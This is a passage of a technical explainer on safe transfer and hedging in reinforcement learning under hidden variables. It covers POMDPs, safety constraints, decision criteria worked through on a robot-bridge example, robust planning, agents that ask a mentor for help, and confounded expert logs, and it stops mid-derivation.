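# Safe transfer and hedging under unobserved variables in reinforcement learning

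## What is hidden, what is transferred and what counts as safe

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. At each step the agent receives an observation of its environment and picks an action, then receives a number, the reward, that measures how well the step went. Engineers usually train the agent in a simulator or a laboratory, where mistakes do little harm, and then use it somewhere else. The new environment may differ in ways that the agent's sensors do not register, such as a floor with less grip, a heavier load or rotten planks in a bridge. Safe transfer means getting useful behaviour from the agent in the new environment without harm. Hedging is one way to attempt this, by choosing behaviour that is acceptable across several possible versions of the environment instead of best in one of them.

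### Agents, states and beliefs

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. An episode is one complete run of the task, and the return is the sum of the rewards in it. Later rewards are often discounted, which means that each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The return is then r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent takes 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it takes 17. Training usually aims to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over all possible random outcomes, weighted by their probability.

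The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability T(s, a, s′) of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward R(s, a). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The effects of an action can be very uncertain in an MDP, but the agent always knows its current state. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) drops that assumption. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent sees only an observation whose probability depends on the state. The paper gives the example of a robot in an office building where a corridor sometimes looks like a corner. A memoryless policy, which uses only the current observation, makes the robot do the same thing in every spot that looks alike.

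The robot instead needs a belief, which is a probability for each state it might be in. Kaelbling and colleagues give an example with a row of four squares, where the third is the goal and the other three look identical. A move east succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise sends the robot west, and a robot that meets a wall stays where it is. At the start, the robot gives each ordinary square a probability of one third. After each move, it applies Bayes' rule by working out where the move could have led, multiplying each state's probability by the probability of the observation there, and rescaling so that the total is 1. After one move east that doesn't reach the goal, its belief is 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45 for the first, second and fourth squares. After another, it is 0.10, 0.164 and 0.736. Although the robot has seen only identical squares, it has a fair idea of where it is, because from either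 square west of the goal it would probably have reached the goal by now.

A POMDP also does not distinguish between actions that change the world and actions that gather information. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that a robot that stops to ask for directions spends time getting the answer, and a robot that drives into a wall learns that it was in a dead end.

In transfer, the agent is usually uncertain about some property of the environment that affects outcomes, stays fixed for the whole episode and is missing from the observations. Murphy calls an MDP with such a property a contextual MDP, and notes that it is a special kind of POMDP. Researchers call this hidden variable a "context", a "latent variable" or a "hidden parameter". Each setting of the hidden variable gives a variant of the environment, so an agent's belief can be a distribution over variants, such as 70 per cent dry road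 and 30 per cent ice.

### Three ways a variable can be hidden

Black ice looks like an ordinary wet road until the wheels slide. Everything the driver sees beforehand is equally likely on ice and on water, so by Bayes' rule it doesn't change the probability of ice. Remembering these observations or reasoning about them better doesn't help. The designer can add a sensor, or accept behaviour that is tolerable given how often ice occurs. *Transfer Reinforcement Learning under Unobserved Contextual Information* (Zhang and Zavlanos, 2020) considers a robot in a similar position. The robot has no sensors for conditions such as wind or lighting, its policy ignores history, and it must find the single policy with the best return averaged over those conditions.

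A robot's payload is different, because the robot can learn about it by acting. Perez, Such and Karaletsos (2020), in *Generalized Hidden Parameter MDPs*, describe an arm that knows neither the weight it carries nor where it should deliver it. They write that the effects of such variables are "felt" but not directly observed. If the arm pushes and the load rises more slowly than a light object would, the agent's belief shifts towards a heavy one. The agent learns from about a dozen training tasks how such variables affect motion and reward, then infers their values for a new task within a single episode. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) also treats gravity and friction as fixed within an episode and inferable from the history of interaction.

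An agent that relies on inference has to act before it has inferred anything. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) therefore starts the agent cautiously, with a broad prior guess, and relaxes the caution as real data sharpen the estimate. Under its theorem, a safe setting of the caution parameter exists once the agent has collected more than some minimum amount of real data. That minimum may be zero, but if it isn't, the theorem does not cover the first moments of deployment.

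The remaining case is the least intuitive because the agent can see the variable. In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) imagine a robotic zookeeper that must find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. It can peek through the habitat windows, which finds the otters 95 per cent of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map that marks their enclosure unambiguously. In the training zoos the robot can learn to read every map perfectly, so following the map works better than peeking, and standard training teaches it to do that. In a new zoo it may misread the map, and if it reads fewer than 95 per cent of new maps correctly, it would have done better to peek. Ghosh and colleagues call this problem an epistemic POMDP, in which many possible environments fit what the agent saw in training and it must act in one of them without knowing which.

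These problems need different remedies. More training zoos would help the zookeeper learn to read maps, but more training drives won't help a camera that cannot tell ice from water. To handle the payload, the agent needs memory and a little time. How we classify a problem depends on the agent as much as on the world. If the car had a sensor that picked up a faint difference in the road's shine, but had trained on only three icy mornings, it would be in the same position as the zookeeper with the map, receiving the information it needs without having learned to use it.

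### What moves from training to use

Most of the literature is about transferring a trained policy. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) defines zero-shot policy transfer as training on one set of variants and maximising the return on another, with no further training there. The policy may use the history of the current episode, so an agent that works out its payload during an episode still counts as zero-shot, because it updates its belief and not its policy. The most common case is the move from a simulator to a physical robot, often after domain randomisation, which means training on environments whose properties the designer draws at random from a fixed distribution. The survey gives two reasons for leaving out further training. Current algorithms often learn too slowly or too dangerously to train in the real world, and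 where the stakes are high, somebody has to verify the policy, which is expensive and would have to be repeated after each update.

Recorded experience can also be transferred from one agent to another. In Zhang and Zavlanos's set-up, a demonstrator that can observe the hidden variable acts well and logs its states, actions, rewards and next states, but not the hidden variable. A learner without the demonstrator's sensors then uses the log to reduce the practice it needs. A log is more flexible than a policy because any learning algorithm can produce it and any can use it. It also carries a risk of confounding, because the hidden variable influenced both the recorded actions and their outcomes. An action may therefore look better in the log than it will turn out to be for a learner that cannot tell when to use it.

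A safety rule may also be transferred, usually as a shield, a component that checks each proposed action at run time and replaces those it predicts to be unsafe. To make these predictions, a shield needs a model of what actions do. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, observe that existing methods typically assume that the designer knows the safety-relevant dynamics, which is seldom true in practice. A shield that relies on braking distances measured on a dry floor will approve actions it ought to block in a warehouse with a wet one. Their shield estimates the dynamics from samples and guards against the worst case consistent with those samples. This caution lowers return while samples are few.

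### What counts as safe

A policy's average return doesn't show whether it is safe. A delivery robot that takes an hour over a ten-minute trip has a low return but has hurt nobody, while a policy with a high average return can occasionally cause a catastrophe. Suppose that a policy gets a return of 10 in 999 episodes out of 1,000 and −1,000 in the other. Its average return is 8.99, so an agent that maximises expected return will prefer it to a policy that gets 8 every time. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) explains that catastrophes also break conventional algorithms' assumption that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. For example, a robot stuck at the bottom of a ravine can't get back to the states it was in before it fell.

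One response is to keep harm out of the reward and count it in a separate signal, the safety cost, with a stated limit. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car whose total energy use before it reaches a charger must stay below what the battery holds. Other limits apply at every step, such as a speed limit. Wachi and colleagues list seven common formulations, which differ in important ways. Some limit the expected total cost over an episode, some limit the probability of ever entering an unsafe state, and the strictest require that no episode, or no single step, exceed the limit.

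Two of these criteria can rank the same policies in opposite order, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose each step in an unsafe area has a cost of 1. Policy A enters the area in 1 per cent of episodes and stays for 50 steps, while policy B enters it in 30 per cent of episodes and stays for one step. The expected cost per episode is 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B. A limit of 0.4 on expected cost therefore allows only B, while a limit of 5 per cent on the probability of ever entering the area allows only A.

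The probability of at least one unsafe step can never exceed the expected number of unsafe steps. Holding the expected number below 0.05 therefore also holds the probability below 5 per cent, though it may rule out acceptable policies. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) rely on this bound to train robots in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Training directly on the probability limit tended to stall learning, perhaps because the signal was so sparse, so they used a smoothed cost instead.

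A large penalty in the reward sometimes works as well as a separate limit. When Mestres and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to squat without dropping below a set height, an ordinary algorithm with a penalty did about as well as their constrained one, provided the penalty had the right weight. But the right weight varied a great deal with the task, and they saw no clear way to choose it in advance.

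Breaching a limit is also different from causing a catastrophe. A robot that exceeds its speed limit for half a second may harm nothing. Policy A stays within its 5 per cent limit, but if the unsafe area is a ravine, one episode in a hundred still ends in a fall.

### A bridge of unknown soundness

In this invented example, a delivery robot reaches a river. The bridge is either sound or weak, and the robot cannot tell which from the bank. Crossing gives a reward of 10 if the bridge is sound and −20 if it is weak. Taking a long road around the river gives 4 in either case. The robot can also inspect the bridge first, which reveals its condition but subtracts 1 from the reward. It then crosses if the bridge is sound, for 10 − 1 = 9, or takes the road if the bridge is weak, for 4 − 1 = 3.

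| Choice | Bridge sound | Bridge weak |
|---|---|---|
| Cross at once | 10 | −20 |
| Take the long road | 4 | 4 |
| Inspect, then choose | 9 | 3 |

The hidden variable is whether the bridge is sound, and each column is one variant. If the robot does not inspect the bridge, the first evidence of weakness is the collapse, as with black ice. If it does inspect, it can learn during the episode whether the bridge is sound, just as it can learn the payload. No row is best in both columns, so the right choice depends on how likely each variant is and on how the designer defines a good decision.

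### Proofs, toy worlds, benchmarks and machines

*Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* (2026) considers a policy trained on a simplified model and then used on the full system, where an inner controller tracks the policy's commands. The paper proves a minimum probability that the full system stays safe up to a chosen time, and this bound improves as the controller tracks more closely. The theorem relies on six assumptions and does not apply to a real machine that violates any of them.

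Such conditions can be hard to meet. In the analysis of Mestres and colleagues, the number of episodes required for each policy update grows slightly faster than the number of policy parameters, and with the inverse square of the tolerated error. With 100,000 parameters, an error of 0.1, a 1 per cent chance of failure per update and gradient estimates bounded by 1 (illustrative values, not theirs), their formula gives about 350 million episodes per update.

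Toy tasks are useful for isolating the cause of a failure. Ghosh and colleagues had an agent guess the label of a small picture of clothing until it was right, losing a point for each wrong guess. On unfamiliar pictures, the standard agent repeated its first wrong guess indefinitely. Two modified agents, one that guessed at random after an error and one that worked by elimination, did no better in training but clearly better on new pictures. The agents differed only in what they did after a mistake, so it is hard to dispute that this caused the gap. The experiment leaves open whether the same fault matters in tasks with millions of possible situations.

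Benchmarks test that sort of scale. In Procgen, a suite of video games with computer-generated levels, the standard protocol trains an agent on 200 levels of a game for 25 million steps and tests it on the full range of levels. Kirk and colleagues stress that this approach is imprecise because a single random seed determines everything about a level. When an agent fails on new levels, researchers cannot easily tell which change caused the failure. Kirk and colleagues recommend environments that combine generated levels with properties the researcher can set directly.

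Experiments on physical machines show whether a method's assumptions hold in practice and what happens when they do not. Mestres and colleagues ran their policies on a humanoid robot and a small drone, and they report that the experiments did not meet some conditions of their theorems, including the required number of episodes. The drone still avoided obstacles, and the policies were safer in practice than the guarantees implied. This is encouraging for the method but does not test the guarantee. Hardware experiments also involve few trials, so they are weak evidence about rare events. A policy that fails once in 1,000 runs will get through 50 trials without a failure about 95 per cent of the time.

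## Theory of acting well when the task variant is unknown

Decision theory has several criteria for choosing what to do at the bridge, and they lead to different choices from the same numbers. Suppose the robot knows that one bridge in ten is weak.

### Four criteria on one bridge

The usual criterion in reinforcement learning is expected return. Crossing at once gives 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7. The long road gives 4, and inspecting gives 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 3 = 8.4, so the robot should inspect.

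Maximin compares choices by their worst returns. These are −20 for crossing, 4 for the road and 3 for inspecting, so the robot takes the road. The worst return for inspecting is 3 because a robot that finds the bridge weak then takes the road, and inspecting reduces the return by 1.

Minimax regret compares each return with the best one available in the same variant, which is 10 on a sound bridge and 4 on a weak one. Crossing has no regret on a sound bridge but a regret of 24 on a weak one, because the robot gets −20 when it could have had 4. Taking the road has a regret of 6 on a sound bridge and none on a weak one. Inspecting has a regret of 1 in both variants, because the robot then makes the right choice and the inspection reduces its return by only 1. The robot therefore inspects, since that option has the smallest worst-case regret.

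A designer can also average the worst tenth of outcomes, a criterion known in finance as conditional value at risk. Exactly a tenth of bridges are weak here, so the worst tenth of outcomes are those at weak bridges. The averages are −20, 4 and 3, so the robot takes the road.

| Choice | Expected return | Worst return | Largest regret | Average of worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross at once | 7 | −20 | 24 | −20 |
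| Take the long road | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Inspect, then choose | 8.4 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

If the bridge is weak with probability p, the expected return is 10 − 30p for crossing, 9 − 6p for inspecting and 4 for taking the road. Inspecting is the best choice when p is between 1/24 (about 4 per cent) and 5/6 (about 83 per cent), so the robot needs only a very rough estimate of p.

When p is below 1/24, a robot that maximises expected return crosses without inspecting. At p = 0.04, crossing has an expected return of 8.8 and inspecting has 8.76, so the robot accepts one collapse in 25 crossings for an average gain of 0.04 over inspecting. A designer who finds this unacceptable has set the penalty for a collapse too low, or needs a separate limit on the probability of a collapse.

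The average of the worst tenth also depends on p. While p is below 0.1, weak bridges make up a fraction 10p of the worst tenth, so the criterion works like expected return with p multiplied by ten. The thresholds therefore fall by a factor of ten, to 1/240 and 1/12. The robot inspects at p = 0.05 and takes the road at p = 0.1.

Maximin and minimax regret need no estimate of p, which is much of their appeal when nobody knows how common weak bridges are. Minimax regret also has a proven link to goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal. But maximin can fail to favour gathering information even when doing so carries no penalty. If inspecting had no penalty, it would return 10 on a sound bridge and 4 on a weak one, while the road returns 4 on both. Maximin ranks them equally because both have a worst return of 4, although inspecting is never worse and usually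 much better. Maximin also can't separate the choices when the worst variant is equally bad whatever the robot does. If a landslide might block both routes and make every choice return −30, all three choices have the same worst return. Every choice has zero regret in that case, so minimax regret still leads the robot to inspect.

A choice based on regret can depend on options that the robot would never take. Without inspection, the largest regret is 6 for the road and 24 for crossing, so the robot takes the road. Now suppose it could also cross with a double load, which yields 40 if the bridge is sound and −100 if it is weak. The largest regret is then 36 for the road and 30 for crossing with a normal load, both on a sound bridge, and 104 for the double load, on a weak one. The robot therefore crosses with a normal load.

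Randomising can also lower the largest expected regret. If the robot can neither inspect the bridge nor carry a double load, and it crosses with probability q, its expected regret is 6(1 − q) on a sound bridge and 24q on a weak one. Raising q lowers the first and raises the second, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal. That happens at q = 0.2, where the expected regret is 4.8, compared with 6 for always taking the road. This improvement holds only on average, before the robot draws its random number. A robot that crosses a weak bridge still has a regret of 24. Randomising seems a poor choice where harm is irreversible, because the robot will fall through a fifth of all weak bridges when it could have avoided them all by taking the road.

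### Planning for what the agent will learn

A robot that knew the bridge's condition would never inspect it, because inspecting is only second best whether the bridge is sound, when crossing directly is best, or weak, when taking the road is best. Inspecting is best only for a robot that doesn't know the condition, because it can use the result to choose its route. If the robot could learn the condition without reducing its return, its expected return would be 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4, compared with 7 for the best choice without inspecting. The information therefore adds 2.4 to the expected return, while inspecting subtracts 1.

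A Bayes-adaptive MDP extends this reasoning to any number of steps. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) defines its state as a pair (s, h), where s is the physical state and h is the history of states, actions and rewards so far. The agent uses h to update its belief about which MDP it is in. The Bayes-adaptive MDP's rewards and transition probabilities are averages of those of the possible MDPs, weighted by that belief. Nothing in this model is hidden, because the agent knows its own history. The best policy in it is the Bayes-optimal policy for the original problem.

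Lidayan and colleagues give the example of a caterpillar that hatches on a weed with a sure supply of food. In one case in ten, a neighbouring bush has better food, but getting there uses energy and means missing meals. The bush's reward looks random to the caterpillar until it takes a bite, after which it knows which environment it is in. To value the trip correctly, it has to take into account that it would stay if the bush is good and otherwise return to the weed for ever. A caterpillar that discounts the future heavily should stay on the weed. A Bayes-optimal agent may therefore never discover the best policy for its variant, because it expects to lose more reward by exploring than it would gain.

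Whether to inspect also depends on how many times the agent will use the information. Suppose the delivery robot must make N trips over the same river, inspects at most once, and is lost for good if the bridge collapses. Inspecting first gives 10N − 1 on a sound bridge and 4N − 1 on a weak one, while crossing unchecked gives 10N on a sound bridge and −20 on a weak one. Inspecting is better when p exceeds 1/(4N + 20). This threshold is 1/24 for one trip, as before, and falls to 1/100 for 20 trips.

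Exact planning of this kind soon becomes impossible because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. With four actions and two possible observations at each step, there are 8²⁰ histories of 20 steps, or about 10¹⁸. Practical methods therefore approximate the Bayes-optimal policy, but some of these approximations lose the behaviour that makes it useful.

### The epistemic POMDP

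Lidayan and colleagues judge an agent by the return it collects while it learns. Ghosh and colleagues use the same mathematics for an agent that has finished training and gets a single test episode. Let D be everything the agent saw in training. Updating a prior over possible environments on D gives a posterior P(M | D), which covers every environment M that still fits the evidence. In the epistemic POMDP, each episode begins with a random draw of M from this posterior, and the agent acts in M until the episode ends. The full state is the pair (M, s), but the agent observes only s.

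Each M is a complete description of how the world works, not just of a single level. For the robotic zookeeper that can either follow a map or peek through windows, each M includes a rule for reading maps in any zoo. Many such rules fit the training zoos equally well but give different readings of the maps in new zoos.

Ghosh and colleagues prove that a policy's expected return at test time equals its return in the epistemic POMDP. The proof is short because both quantities average the same returns over the same posterior. It assumes that the true environment is drawn from the prior. Nobody can write down such a prior for the appearance of every possible zoo map, so the result is more useful for diagnosing failures than as a method.

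The same explanation applies to the zookeeper as to the bridge. In every environment in the posterior, the best policy is to walk straight to the right enclosure, so peeking is never the best policy. Yet peeking beats following the map in the epistemic POMDP if the robot misreads too many new maps. Peeking succeeds 95 per cent of the time, so a robot that knew how confident it was in its reading of each map could do better still by following the map when its confidence exceeds 95 per cent and peeking otherwise.

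The best policy under uncertainty can consist of actions that are not the best in any environment. The proof uses two equally likely environments, A and B, and three actions. Staying gives 0 in both environments. One switch gives 1 in A and −2 in B, and the other gives −2 in A and 1 in B. Either switch averages −0.5, so an agent without memory should always stay, although staying is not the best action in either environment. No method can construct this policy by combining the best policies for A and B, because neither ever stays. Similarly, in a committee of two robots, one trained on sound bridges and one on weak ones, the first would cross the bridge and the second would take the road, but neither would inspect the bridge.

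Given enough steps, an agent with memory could do better than stay. It could try one switch, which would lose 0.5 on average, see the result and then earn 1 at every later step. The best policy in an epistemic POMDP therefore generally needs memory, even when the real environment is a fully observed MDP. Earlier events in the episode are evidence about M, which a memoryless policy cannot use.

### Guessing with and without memory

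In the clothing task, the agent guesses the label of a picture until it is right, and each wrong guess incurs a penalty of 1. The best policies for this task have an exact form. An agent with memory should never repeat a wrong guess, so it only has to choose the order of its guesses. It should guess labels from most to least probable under its posterior, because any other order tries a less probable label before a more probable one, which increases the expected number of wrong guesses.

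A memoryless agent draws each guess from fixed probabilities π(y). If the true label is y, it needs 1/π(y) guesses on average, of which all but the last are wrong. The expected number of wrong guesses is therefore

Σ p(y)/π(y) − 1.

The best policy minimizes this sum while keeping the guessing probabilities adding up to 1. At the minimum, moving a little probability from one label to another must not change the sum to first order. A small increase in π(y) lowers the sum at a rate of p(y)/π(y)², so this ratio must be the same for every label. Therefore, π(y) is proportional to the square root of p(y).

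If two labels have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, an agent that works by elimination tries the likelier label first and makes 0.2 wrong guesses on average. Under the square-root rule, the agent guesses the likelier label with probability 2/3 and the other with probability 1/3, so it averages 0.8/(2/3) + 0.2/(1/3) − 1 = 0.8 wrong guesses. An agent that guesses in proportion to the probabilities averages 0.8/0.8 + 0.2/0.2 − 1 = 1.0, the same as tossing a fair coin for each guess.

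The standard agent repeatedly guesses the likelier label, so in a fifth of its episodes every guess is wrong. Ghosh and colleagues ended episodes after 20 steps, so this agent would average 0.2 × 20 = 4 wrong guesses per episode. With no time limit, the average would be infinite. The best memoryless policy here randomizes its guesses, because it then eventually stops repeating a wrong one.

A policy that is optimal in almost every environment can still do arbitrarily badly on average. Suppose that switching earns a reward of 1 per step in 90 per cent of environments and −19 in the rest, while staying always earns 0. Always switching is optimal in most environments, but it averages 0.9 − 1.9 = −1 per step. A policy that tosses a coin between switching and staying does better, averaging −0.5. The average for always switching falls without limit as the penalty in the rare environments grows.

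Adding randomness everywhere does not fix this. Ghosh and colleagues show why with a tree of left and right turns, in which the goal is equally likely to be at the far left or the far right, and a wrong ending sends the agent back to the start. An agent without memory should choose at random at the first junction and then keep going the same way, which reaches the goal in half of its attempts. With 20 junctions and a 10 per cent chance of a wrong turn at each one after the first, it succeeds in about 7 per cent of attempts. If it chooses left or right with equal probability at every junction, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. A policy with no randomness always ends in the same place, so it never reaches a goal that is somewhere else.

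Many algorithms give the agent an entropy bonus, which rewards varied behaviour. In one special family of goal-reaching problems, this bonus produces exactly the square-root rule. In general, though, its size doesn't depend on what the agent is unsure about, so it makes the agent randomise at familiar junctions as well as unfamiliar ones. Ghosh and colleagues built an algorithm called LEEP on these ideas and tested it on Procgen games. LEEP instead trains several policies on overlapping samples of levels and penalises disagreement between them.

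### When the environment is an adversary

These methods all rely on a belief over environments. A designer who does not trust that belief may prefer to plan for the worst case. A robust MDP replaces each transition probability with a set of possible values, and the agent maximizes the return it can guarantee whichever values are true. Planners usually assume that the worst value for one state and action does not restrict the worst value for any other. This independence assumption, called rectangularity, lets them work backwards one state at a time.

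The worst case that the planner computes may not match any fixed variant. For example, a robot might choose between an exposed path with a reward of 10 and a sheltered path with a reward of 3. The exposed path has two exposed squares. A south wind subtracts 6 from the reward on one of them, and a north wind subtracts 6 on the other. If the wind keeps the same direction all day, the robot gets at least 4 on the exposed path and should take it. Under rectangularity, the wind may turn between the squares and subtract 12, so the planner computes a worst case of −2 for the exposed path and chooses the sheltered one. *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (Galesloot, Andriushchenko et al., 2025) makes the general point that such models allow the environment to change completely at every step, which can be far too cautious.

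Rectangularity does further harm when the agent could learn, because inferring a hidden variable relies on the variable staying the same, and rectangularity lets it change. If the bridge may be sound when the robot inspects it and weak when the robot crosses, the inspection is worthless.

When the variant stays fixed throughout an episode, information about it is valuable again, but learning is hard. In a latent MDP, each episode uses one MDP drawn at random from a finite set, and the agent isn't told which. *RL for Latent MDPs* (Kwon and colleagues, 2021) shows that, in the worst case, the number of episodes an agent needs to learn a near-optimal policy grows at least as fast as (SA)ᴹ, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and M the number of variants. With 10 states and 4 actions, and ignoring constants, that is 1,600 episodes for two variants and about 100 million for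 five.

In the hard cases, the agent must find a particular sequence of actions, like the combination to a lock. Every incomplete sequence leads to the same observations on average over the variants, so the agent learns nothing until it happens to try the complete one. Real variants, such as light and heavy payloads, are often easier to tell apart. Kwon and colleagues show that learning no longer takes an exponential number of episodes when the variants are separated enough and the agent starts with a good initial estimate.

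### Searching for the worst model

Galesloot and colleagues instead assume that the designer has a list of possible models but does not know which one applies. They call such a list a hidden-model POMDP. Each model is a POMDP, all of them share the same actions and observations, and one of them holds for the whole episode. The goal is to find the policy whose return in its worst model is highest, which is maximin with fixed variants.

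No algorithm can solve this problem in general, even when every model is fully specified, because planning in a POMDP over an infinite horizon is undecidable. The method therefore searches for a controller with a small, fixed number of memory nodes. The controller's current node and observation determine the probability of each action and of each next node.

In the running example, a robot has to cross a small grid that has a rock in one of three positions, and wind sometimes pushes the robot south. The robot cannot see its own position, only whether the rock is in its current row. A controller designed for one rock position hits the rock at least once on average when the rock is in some other position. A controller with two memory nodes, designed for all three positions, infers the rock's position during the episode and has at most a 2 per cent chance of hitting it.

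To find such a controller, the program alternates between finding the model in which the current controller does worst and improving the controller for that model. Checking every model separately would take too long, so the program merges the models wherever an action has the same effect in them and searches the merged version with a verification tool called PAYNT. It then makes ten small adjustments to the controller's probabilities to raise the return in the worst model, and searches again. Raising the return in one model can lower it in another, so the worst-case return sometimes drops. When time runs out, the program keeps the best controller it has found, which may not be the best possible.

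At the bridge, this procedure moves the robot away from inspecting. The worst model for a robot that inspects is the weak bridge, where its return is 3. The best adjustment for a weak bridge is to skip the inspection and take the road, which returns 4. No later adjustment can raise the worst return above 4. Memory helps under maximin when, as with the rock, learning improves the outcome in the worst model.

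Galesloot and colleagues tested the method on six problems with between 81 and about 131,000 models. They compared it with ordinary solvers given only ten models, because those solvers could not handle the full lists. On the largest problem, the best ordinary solver reached 64 per cent of the new method's worst-case score. Results on the smaller problems were mixed. On one with 140 models, three of the four ordinary solvers did slightly better than the new method. On another with 1,600, the new method did 23 per cent better when trained on ten models than on all of them, perhaps because the hour allowed was too short for the full list.

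Another comparison tested how much the search for the worst model helps. Picking a model at random instead, which is close to domain randomisation, worked almost as well on the problem with 140 models. On the largest problem it did much worse, and its results fluctuated widely during training. This makes sense if random draws seldom include the few models that matter most.

The worst-case score is a true lower bound for every model on the list, which a test on sampled environments can't provide. But it doesn't cover models the designer forgot to include. Robohub's *Learning robust controllers that work across many partially observable environments* (2025) also acknowledges that the results come from simulated worlds with discrete states, while robots move continuously.

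### Asking before an irreversible mistake

An agent may have no list of possible models and no way to inspect its environment before it acts. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call the extreme case "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and nothing tells the agent which is which. The agent can't safely try either action, but ignoring one may mean missing the high reward. No algorithm can guarantee a good result without a further assumption, such as that every mistake is reversible or that the agent already knows a safe policy. Plaut and colleagues instead assume that the agent can ask a mentor for help.

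The theory begins with *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024). At each step the agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, which the agent never observes, and the product of these probabilities is the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run. The agent should come close to the mentor's chance while asking less and less often. A small average risk is not enough, because a risk of one in a thousand per step leaves only a 37 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 steps.

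The agent also needs some way to apply an answer to new inputs. Plaut and colleagues assume local generalisation, which means that using the mentor's answer for a similar input can cost only a little safety. Formally, if μ(x, a) is the probability that action a is safe on input x, and m(x) is the mentor's action there, then

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

for some constant L. If a doctor has said what to do about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, the same advice should be nearly as safe for a similar spot of 3.1 mm.

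Even with this assumption, the task is impossible in general. The proof divides the range of inputs into many small sections, each with its own safe action, so the agent learns nothing about one section from an answer in another. With a million steps, 10,000 sections, L = 1 and 1,000 questions, the agent gets no answer in at least 90% of the sections, and in those it guesses wrong about half the time. It makes about 450,000 wrong guesses, each adding an average risk of 1 in 40,000. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is therefore about 1 in 77,000, while a mentor who knows the safe action in every section is certain to avoid it.

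The task becomes possible if the agent knows a sufficiently simple class of policies that includes the mentor's. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every pattern of two actions. If it is finite, the agent can succeed as long as the inputs do not concentrate too heavily in any small region. If an adversary may choose each input exactly, the theorem instead requires a finite Littlestone dimension, the number of mistakes such an adversary can force on the best possible learner. For example, the class of rules that switch from one action to another at some point on a line has a VC dimension of 1 but an infinite Littlestone dimension.

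The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy and usually follows one drawn according to the weights. At occasional random steps, it asks the mentor what to do and lowers the weights of the policies that disagree with the answer, which limits how many mistakes it makes. It also keeps a record of the mentor's answers on unfamiliar inputs. Before acting, it checks whether the mentor chose the same action on a recorded input close to the present one, and asks the mentor if not. Any remaining mistake is therefore an action that the mentor chose on a similar input, so by local generalisation it adds little risk. As the run gets longer, both the agent's total extra risk and the share of steps on which it asks go to zero.

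The 2025 paper extends this to ordinary reward, in MDPs with irreversible transitions, infinitely many states and no resets. Plaut and colleagues compare the agent's return with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so an agent that enters Hell gets no credit for then acting as well as it can there. The algorithm never observes the risks, so its guarantee holds for every risk function that satisfies local generalisation. This makes the extension possible, because reaching any given set of states can be treated as the catastrophe. The agent must therefore visit much the same states as the mentor would, and earn nearly the same reward.

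Over T steps, the bound on the number of questions the agent asks grows as T raised to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where n is the number of dimensions that describe a state. For a million steps, ignoring constants, that is about 32,000 questions with one dimension and 530,000 with ten, which is more than half of the steps. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It also needs a mentor who is always available and a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a state is, which nobody has yet built. The guarantee is relative to the mentor, so an agent with a reckless mentor learns to be about as reckless.

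The theorem also assumes that the agent sees the full state, so it does not cover the hidden variables in the bridge example. Suppose the robot sees two bridges that look identical, one sound and one weak, and a mentor knows which is which. The robot asks for help at the sound bridge, and the mentor crosses. Local generalisation fails at the weak bridge, because it is at a distance of zero from the sound one but the safe action is not to cross. The robot has no reason to treat the weak bridge as unfamiliar, so it may cross without asking.

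## Theory of learning from an expert who saw more than the learner

A robot with no mentor to ask may still have a log of an expert's past trips. The log is confounded if the expert could see whether each bridge was sound but recorded only the choices it made and the rewards it received.

Suppose three bridges in ten are weak, and only the expert can tell which. The expert crosses only sound bridges, so in the log 70 per cent of trips cross the bridge and earn 10, while the other 30 per cent take the long road and earn 4. Every entry in the log is correct, but a learner that compares these averages will cross every bridge, including the weak ones that the expert avoided. Crossing a weak bridge earns −20, so the learner will earn 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1 per trip on average, although it could have earned 4 by always taking the road.

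### The gap between recorded and actual rewards

Zhang and Zavlanos describe the problem in the notation of causal inference. E[r | a] is the average reward in the records where the expert took action a. E[r | do(a)] is the average reward for an agent that takes a regardless of the variant. If u is the hidden variable, both are averages of the same rewards with different weights:

E[r | a] = Σ E[r | a, u] P(u | a)

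E[r | do(a)] = Σ E[r | a, u] P(u)

The sums run over the variants. By Bayes' rule, P(u | a) = P(a | u)P(u)/P(a), where P(a | u) is how often the expert takes a in variant u. Subtracting one average from the other gives

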